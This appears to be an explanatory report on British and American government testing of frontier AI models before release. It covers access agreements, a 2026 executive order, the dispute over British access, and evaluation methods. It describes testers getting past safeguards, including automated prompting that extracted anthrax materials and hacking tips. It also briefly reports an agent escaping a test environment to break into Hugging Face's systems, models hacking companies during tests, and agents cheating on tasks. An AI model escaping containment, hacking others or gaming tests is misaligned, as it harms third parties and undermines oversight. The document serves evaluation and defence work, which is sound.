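# UK and US government testing of AI models before release, and whether other countries can share the results

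## The two institutes and what testing before release means

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government body that tests advanced AI models, often before companies release them. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. They mainly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. They look above all for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither body is a regulator or can stop a release.

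### The British institute

UK AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". That November he hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced the institute there. According to *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of the institute's chief strategy officer, an existing government team called the Foundation Model Taskforce became the institute at the summit.

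UK AISI has grown quickly, from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 now. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

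On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the S in AISI would stand for Security instead of Safety. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament also described practical changes, including a criminal misuse team working jointly with the Home Office, and partnerships with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The research seems to have changed less than the name, as UK AISI still studies whether AI systems reliably behave as their makers intend, and how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

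UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists both the institute and responsibility for AI strategy under the Cabinet Office. Henry de Zoete became director a month later. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). As Sunak's adviser, de Zoete led the government's AI strategy when the institute was set up.

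### The American institute

The Biden administration announced US AISI during the week of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards rather than enforcement. Under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation, pro-science". At an awards ceremony a little earlier, Lutnick had said that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

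CAISI's remit is wider than testing, and much of it concerns competition with other countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", chiefly cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and tracks international competition. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, most of them about spreading American AI and protecting it from rivals. The closest to testing American models was "support the secure deployment of U.S. AI".

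The long title of that NIST page is the body's third name. An executive order by President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described the effects of that change inside the space agency NASA. By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI. Its evaluations from June 2025 to the summer of 2026 appeared under the name CAISI, so that is the name to remember.

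The two bodies differ most in funding and leadership. The American one receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The extra funding Britain announced in October is sixteen times the American budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the American body and dismissed him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

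It is harder to say who directs the work day to day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three senior officials to the White House. In that article, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or deference to industry could alter or mute the findings; others expect the move to give the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. The Associated Press report also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST still lists draft guidance under the new name. Congress had begun asking in August why reports on how safely particular systems performed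 no longer appeared.

### Testing without the power to forbid

When UK AISI finds a way round a model's protections, it tells the company, which tries to fix the weakness. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models in this way, told The New York Times that developers fix the problem and report back. The institute can also warn ministers and security agencies, or publish its findings. Beyond that, it can only try to persuade the company, which could disagree with a finding and release its model the next morning.

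British ministers have been asked several times whether this should change. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, which left the question rather open for the most advanced models (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The tone had shifted a little by the following summer, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In September the government declined to support a bill banning superintelligent AI but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

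The US government has gone no further. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

### Before release, and by whom

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that someone outside the developer's team runs on an AI model before the developer releases it.

Developers also test their own models, and in some respects they are better placed to do it because they know how they trained the model and can run it as long as they like. But they also have a product to sell, and Sunak argued for a public institute because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". An outside tester with ties to the security services may also know things about weapons or attack methods that a company does not. However, an outside tester depends on what the developer agrees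 to hand over and when.

Before release, a developer can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the model back fairly easily. After release, people are already using the model, and if it is open-weight, meaning the company has published its trained parameters for anyone to download, the company cannot recall it. Tests after release are still useful, and an outside body can run them on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published it in June 2026. The model assessments that NIST lists since June 2025 all concern Chinese models, so CAISI's public record contains little about how it tests American models before launch.

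It is not always clear whether testing counts as before or after release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI published its test findings six days after the announcement, before the public could use the model.

### What the testers measure

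A capability test measures what a model can do. The simplest kind is a long exam in which a program gives the model hundreds of questions, on laboratory chemistry for instance, and scores the answers. Such exams are cheap and easy to repeat, but they show what a model knows rather than what it can carry out.

In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the measures a developer has added to make a model refuse or block harmful uses. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. The chatbot declined, but after the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it produced a list of materials and instructions. How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards is as informative as whether it can be done. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest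 chatbot. Safeguard tests and capability tests can produce quite different results for the same model, since a very capable model may be well protected and a weakly protected one may have little harmful knowledge to extract.

In either case, the score depends on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out the most a model can do. A model might fail a programming puzzle in ten minutes but solve it when given two hours and the ability to run its own code. In work listed on the AI Security Institute blog, UK AISI found that raising the computing limit changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks models could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. So although one fair success shows that a model can do a task, a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

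Much of this effort goes into turning a model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps instead of answering one question. A language model on its own only produces text, so software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools. If the task is to find a password on a test computer, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model finds the password or uses up its allowance. Testers can underestimate a capable model if its scaffold is poorly built.

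The two main types of cyber test examine agents. In a capture-the-flag task, a format borrowed from hacking competitions, the agent must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. The designers might build a website with a faulty login page and leave the string in a file that only an administrator should be able to read. An agent that reports the right string has broken in, and a computer can check this without human judgement. Each task tests only one or a few skills.

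Real attacks chain many steps together, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a whole attack. One UK AISI range simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to overcome, about 20 hours' work for a skilled human hacker. The model has to move from machine to machine and use what it learned at each stage in the next. A model that does well on separate tasks may still lose track of what it is doing halfway through.

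Refusals interfere with these tests because a model that declines to attack the range scores zero, whatever its skill. Testers may therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, which will attempt the break-in that the public version refuses. They may also switch off the separate filters that a company runs around its model. UK AISI did this in cyber tests in July 2026 and also allowed internet access. eWeek rightly cautioned against applying the results directly to ordinary customer use. They are closer to a measure of what an attacker could do once the protections had failed.

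### Few testers, many interested governments

UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, according to a House of Lords debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give it their main new models before release. Almost no other government has this access. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have created similar institutes, but UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing.

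Other countries have as much reason as the UK and US to want the test results. A model that can take over a corporate network threatens a bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo as much as one in London. But if every government ran its own tests on the same few models, each would need specialists whom AI companies can pay many times more. UK AISI's salaries below its senior leadership stop at £145,000. Each government would also need a copy of, or a connection to, an unreleased and possibly dangerous system, and companies would have to answer the same questions repeatedly in the weeks before a launch. Relying on another government's tests is cheaper, but it means trusting methods the country did not choose and, in many cases, evidence it is not allowed to see.

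Britain and the United States have shared some of the work since they signed a memorandum in April 2024, and an international network of institutes compares methods. Whether other governments could use their results is a harder question, especially for an authority with legal power over AI companies, such as the European Commission. UK AISI says its mission includes "sharing findings with allies", while CAISI's remit has since 2025 included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

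## How the institutes get access to unreleased models

Outsiders need a company's help to test a model before its release. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to that help, so each relies on voluntary agreements that companies can leave. In 2026 the White House arranged its own early access to American models, and in September it reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them.

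### What the companies agreed to

The first commitments came at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where several governments and the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan was a statement of intent, so each institute still had to work out with each company when testing would start, which version of a model the testers would get and what they could do with their findings.

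US AISI signed separate access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the main term gave it "access to major new models" from each company before and after their public release. That wording lets each company decide which models count as major and whether to give access two months or two days before release. The research service also pointed out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

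CAISI closed part of that gap in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. The new agreements let staff from other parts of the government join the tests through a taskforce CAISI convenes, and allow some testing in classified settings.

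The public knows less about what CAISI tests for. Devin Lynch, who used to work on cyber policy at the White House, wrote at the time that the centre would have to define and publish this, "not just who it's testing with", according to Cybersecurity Dive. But NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

UK AISI has had its own partnerships with Google DeepMind since December 2025 and with Microsoft since May 2026, the same month Microsoft signed with CAISI. The Google DeepMind partnership is a memorandum of understanding that covers joint research as well as access to models. UK AISI cannot enforce either partnership. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take new legislation.

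Companies have several reasons to give the institutes access. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for AI policy and ethics at Microsoft, said in May that companies could not carry out tests related to national security alone because these need government expertise. Cooperating also serves the companies' own interests. A company can cite a government test when asked whether its model is safe, and it may hope that cooperating will keep testing voluntary. The Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models when CAISI announced the May agreements, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

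### The American review of hacking ability

The administration had dropped government reviews of AI security because it thought them too burdensome. It began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Much of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against attackers who use AI. Under its third section, which covers new models, government agencies develop secret tests of how well a model can hack and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

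A company that takes part can ask whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get early access. The section rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it before everyone else. Press reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 November and launch it publicly on 1 January, the government's 30 days would start at the beginning of October rather than the beginning of December.

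Under the order, the US government gets access first. The position of foreign testers is unclear because the order does not mention foreign governments. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait for the US agencies to finish and needs their agreement to be on the list. If it doesn't, the order neither permits nor prohibits its access.

The order doesn't mention CAISI either. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role through the director of NIST. That is a small role for CAISI, which already had agreements with the companies and had done dozens of evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models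 and how much the public should see. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order.

The order is also much narrower than the work of either institute, because its secret tests cover only hacking. A model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold, and so the 30-day arrangement wouldn't apply to it. CAISI and UK AISI could still test such a model under their own agreements.

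### A finished framework that few people can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Before that, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

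Few further details came out afterwards. The tests and the threshold are classified, and officials tell developers the threshold only "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. The framework is not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not confirm which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model, according to the CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier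 models*.

The most important missing detail for other governments was the list of trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not answer several requests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later.

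There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to stay just under the threshold, and an attacker might learn which skills worry the government. But this doesn't justify the White House hiding the rules on who gets a model and when. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

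It is also debatable how voluntary the system is. In June the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Still, a company that has seen a competitor's models temporarily taken off the market will probably be more reluctant to decline an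 invitation to have its own tested.

The Congressional Research Service also saw the opposite risk, that the government may miss the models it most needs to see if a major developer declines or the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Thirty days may also be too short to find a model's problems.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. It objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term contracts, take no money from AI developers, and already have secure buildings and technical staff. The federation also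 wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because nobody can currently tell who qualifies or why.

The second proposal would matter more to foreign governments. With published criteria, UK AISI could at least find out whether it was eligible and what it would have to change. The first proposal's new assessors would make mistakes less likely, but the Defense Department, which is the NSA's parent department, would choose them and already pays them. Although independent of the companies, they would not really be independent of the government whose judgement they were checking. They also would not help a foreign regulator much, because their findings would presumably be as secret as the tests.

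### How British access broke down

In June, the US government used export controls to block Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The controls were temporary but legally binding. What happened in September was less formal and is harder to reconstruct.

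On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. UK AISI did not get access, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

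Anthropic probably wasn't free to choose its own testers, since its announcement said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". The decision had at first looked like the company's. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, and described British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier AI.

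Mythos 5.1 was a worse loss for UK AISI than an ordinary new model would have been. When a company sells a model to the public, UK AISI can test it after release like any other customer, but it can't test Mythos 5.1 that way because only selected American organisations can use it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. Executive Order 14409 gives the same office a role in designing the tests. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government made the request to ensure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and "because they're American companies". The official said the same policy applied to every new frontier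 model.

A British official, unnamed like Politico's sources, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. When reporters asked, neither company would comment and the White House did not respond. No one on the American side has confirmed the request by name in this coverage.

The official's last claim, about every new frontier model, is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier testing. UK AISI had tested Mythos in the spring, and if Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model it had not tested before release, it had tested others before release too. Either American agencies used to go first but still let the British test before launch, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

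It is less certain which other models the companies held back. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some coverage treated these as withheld from UK AISI too. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, asked both companies to confirm this but had received no answer by publication. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the request, citing Mythos 5.1 as its example.

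The British government mostly worked in private. Trump and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had met at the United Nations on 22 September, but the reports don't show whether they discussed the matter. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal, and UK AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

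There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request. Reuters repeated the Telegraph's story without confirming it, and Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treated access as restored, but they also relied on the Telegraph.

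The figure of 17 days without access is the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual gap was longer for at least one model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal.

According to Reuters, the reversal means American developers can give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Companies can still choose not to. Neither Reuters nor Butcher named a model that UK AISI had received since, or said whether it could now test Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether American agencies still go first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

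Narayan planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that the leading companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce stricter rules for reporting AI-related security breaches, aimed at companies that run critical infrastructure. As Butcher described them, these measures would not give UK AISI a right to see any model.

### Whether the Americans should go first

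The official's security argument is more convincing than the remark about American companies. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in software the US government uses, and anyone with access to the model could find the same flaws until someone fixes them. It makes sense to fix as many as possible before more people can use the model. The executive order set up a clearinghouse for this purpose, where agencies and companies check newly found flaws and coordinate repairs.

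Giving the institutes access to unreleased models also adds to the risk of theft, because each extra organisation with access is another place a thief could target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

It is understandable that a government would want to be the first to examine a powerful technology built by its own companies. Britain would probably want the same if the leading developers were British.

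These arguments support a short head start better than excluding British testers. UK AISI has long handled unreleased models, works with Britain's cyber defence agency, and tells companies about the weaknesses it finds. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so if British testers found a flaw in it, they would have good reason to report it, and American systems would benefit from the fix. The theft argument applies more strongly to the trusted partners, because they outnumber foreign testers and many are probably less experienced at guarding secrets.

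Delay also reduces the time for useful testing. If UK AISI can start only after the Americans have finished, it may get a model at the same time as the trusted partners. If the public launch followed a week later, UK AISI would have a week to run tests that the developer could still act on. Some of those tests, such as those on biological weapons, would be delayed to protect American networks even though they have nothing to do with network security.

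The most serious drawback is losing a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists complained that nobody outside the NSA's process could catch its mistakes. UK AISI is one of the few bodies that could, because it has its own tests and staff and takes no part in the American decision. It is most useful as a check when it tests a model at the same time as the Americans, while the developer can still fix the problems either of them finds.

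A government that can suspend and restore access to models can also attach conditions to it. There is no evidence that the White House did so in October. But UK AISI now knows that it can lose access at short notice, which could make it more careful about publishing results that embarrass an American company or contradict an American agency. Other countries that hope to use British results would also depend on this access, because UK AISI can only share findings about models it has been able to test.

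Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They blame the companies' weakening goodwill, which is only partly convincing, because the goodwill that weakened was mostly the US government's. In September the companies seem to have been responding to a request from that government, and Anthropic said publicly that it wanted to widen access quickly.

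Parliament could make testing by UK AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. That would deal with a company that didn't want to cooperate, and it might give American officials a reason to allow the tests, since their companies would otherwise lose British customers. But a British law can't cancel an American export control. If the White House repeated what it did in June, a company would surely keep its model out of Britain rather than break American law. A British law would also do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers.

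Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make UK AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build up Britain's private AI testing industry, partly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and some American evaluators already use. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet the government's requirements. They also want the institute to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents.

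These measures are sensible, and none needs White House permission. They would keep UK AISI useful during another interruption and give other countries better tools for testing the models they can get. They would not replace early access, because the institutes would still need the models to run the tests on. UK AISI currently gets unreleased American models when the company is willing and the US government doesn't object.

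## How a test is run, from access to report

Testing before release has to fit between a company handing over a model and launching it, so UK AISI does as much of the work as it can before the handover. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out the whole procedure for the first time in October 2024, though some of it was still an aim. The institute has since published many of its tools, and it tightened its security after an incident in July 2026.

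### Choosing the model and planning the test

UK AISI concentrates on models it expects to reach the frontier. It judges this partly by how much computing power a company used for training, because more computing tends to produce a more capable model. This method can miss a smaller model with one dangerous speciality, and UK AISI acknowledged that it could overlook risky systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a slightly wider selection that includes some open-source models.

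Besides testing before and after release, the institute would ideally test whenever the danger might have changed, for instance when a developer connects an existing model to web search or when outsiders find a new way round its protections. By October 2026 it was also worried about models still in development. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge at that stage, so a test shortly before launch comes too late for them.

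The testers then write a risk model, which traces how someone could cause harm with the AI's help, to work out what they are looking for. If the worry is an amateur attempting a cyberattack, the testers should ask what an amateur would ask, perhaps using questions from recorded conversations, because an expert's questions might get better answers. They also have to cover several kinds of hacking, since UK AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between them. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so the testers use a safer task and ask specialists whether it is a fair substitute.

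Before they receive the model, the testers write down the experiments and draft the report, a practice known as preregistration. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring rules, the scores they will compare the model with and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. The draft might leave a blank for how many of 50 hacking tasks the model solved. The institute's research directors and outside advisers review the plan. The testers leave the final prompts undecided because they can only work them out once they have the model.

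Preregistration saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Outsiders benefit less, because they can't check that the testers followed the plan unless they can see it.

### What the testers ask for

UK AISI needs more access than customers get through the chat window. In 2024 it asked for a helpful-only version of each model, which does not refuse harmful requests, as well as the version the public would get. Testing both shows what the model can do and how much of that its refusals prevent. UK AISI also wants to switch the company's other safeguards on and off for the same reason.

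The testers also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Extra training on hacking problems might bring out skills that no prompt would, and an attacker who stole the model could train it the same way.

Talking with the developer's staff helps because the staff know which prompts and tools suit their model. UK AISI also asks for the company's own test results. If the model solved twice as many tasks in the company's tests as in UK AISI's, UK AISI has probably set something up badly.

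Another request is a guarantee that the company won't log the tests. When a model runs on the company's computers, the company could record every question. If those questions later got into the training data, the next model might do well only because it had seen them. The questions may also draw on sensitive government knowledge about weapons or attackers.

Finally, the testers need enough time to run the tests, check the results and report back before launch. They can start sooner by testing an earlier version that closely resembles the final one. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, for example, covered a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But a developer may change the model after the snapshot, and in 2024 UK AISI had no settled way to decide how similar the two versions had to be.

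With less access, testers are more likely to miss a dangerous ability or to exaggerate one. But more access makes a leak or theft more serious, since a stolen helpful-only model would not refuse harmful requests. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on this problem and produced an "Access–Risk Matrix" for weighing the dangers of different kinds of access.

### Running the tests

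Once the model arrives, the testers begin with elicitation. They try out prompts and tools, and adjust settings such as how varied the answers are. They practise on tasks that don't count towards the results, because otherwise they might tune the model to the test and overstate its ability. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a determined attacker might get out of a model. It published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025.

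The tests run on Inspect, which UK AISI released in April 2024. Inspect sends the questions to the model and has the answers scored. In agent tests, it also provides the scaffold. In August 2025, UK AISI added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate an agent from other systems. In June 2026, it released more of its research software as the Engineering Playbook.

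Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for the testing industry, which would make it cheaper for new firms to start. Inspect also helps governments check each other's work, because one institute can rerun another's test without rebuilding it if it has the same tasks and access to the model.

UK AISI cannot examine every model in depth, so in 2024 it was piloting three tiers of testing.

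| Tier | What the testers do | Time | When they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks with checks and reporting | To find possible problems quickly |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards and some expert testing | One to two weeks | When light tests suggest that a model has passed earlier ones in a dangerous area |
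| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of human users | Several weeks | When a model's abilities jump sharply or standard tests produce worrying results |

In expert testing, a specialist may take the model through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or see how far it can get with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money. This gives a more detailed picture than an automated test, but the testers usually try each scenario only once.

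Studies of human users measure how much a model helps people in practice. One group might attempt a laboratory planning task with the model while another uses only internet search. If the first group does no better, the model's high exam score matters less. These studies are slow, and researchers must find tasks that are harmless but still reveal something about the danger.

A model that went through all three tiers in turn would probably need more than a month of testing. The 30 days in the American executive order would be enough for the first two tiers but often not for the third. So the Congressional Research Service was right to worry about the time limit, especially for the most dangerous models, which need the longest tests.

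The tiers also depend heavily on the automated tests, because the deeper tests may never start if those miss a dangerous ability. UK AISI described this as an open scientific question, and other institutes face the same problem. The French institute, INESIA, also recommends starting with light tests when resources are short, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It adds that evaluators should first decide which results would change a decision.

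### Scoring, checking and reporting

A computer can easily mark multiple-choice questions, but open questions reveal more about what a model can do. Specialists write a marking guide for open questions that lists what a good answer must contain, and another language model marks the answers against it. UK AISI compares those marks with human experts' marks to see whether the automatic marker is reliable.

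Testers give partial credit on some tasks. Counting the steps a model completes in a ten-step task shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss until a model finished all ten. Testers also need a baseline for the score, such as earlier models, experts or people with no special training, depending on whom they are worried about.

A score can still mislead if the scaffold is faulty or if an agent cheats by finding an answer without doing the task. The testers therefore examine transcripts, which record what the agent wrote and did. Since these can be very long, UK AISI has published software to help review them. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Transect helps a reviewer check an interpretation against what the agent did. A third program, optstop, can save computing time by ending a test when further runs would add little.

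The testers then add the results to the draft report and share them with the developer before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-release testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute tries to tell companies enough for them to trust the results and fix the problems, without giving away its full methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

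The report does not certify that the model is safe. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside test to give confident assurance of safety. A company can truthfully say that the institute tested its model, but it shouldn't present the test as approval.

### Keeping models and methods secret

UK AISI has to protect companies' unreleased models and its own knowledge of how to misuse them. Its work can also make a model more dangerous, for example by removing safeguards or training it further.

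The institute divides its staff into groups and keeps a list of names for each. People see only what they need for their role, so someone studying how chatbots influence voters would not automatically have access to an unreleased model in a hacking test. Each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing has a code name, so an outsider who saw a message about a test would find it harder to tell which company was about to launch a model. Security specialists regularly attack the institute's systems to look for weaknesses.

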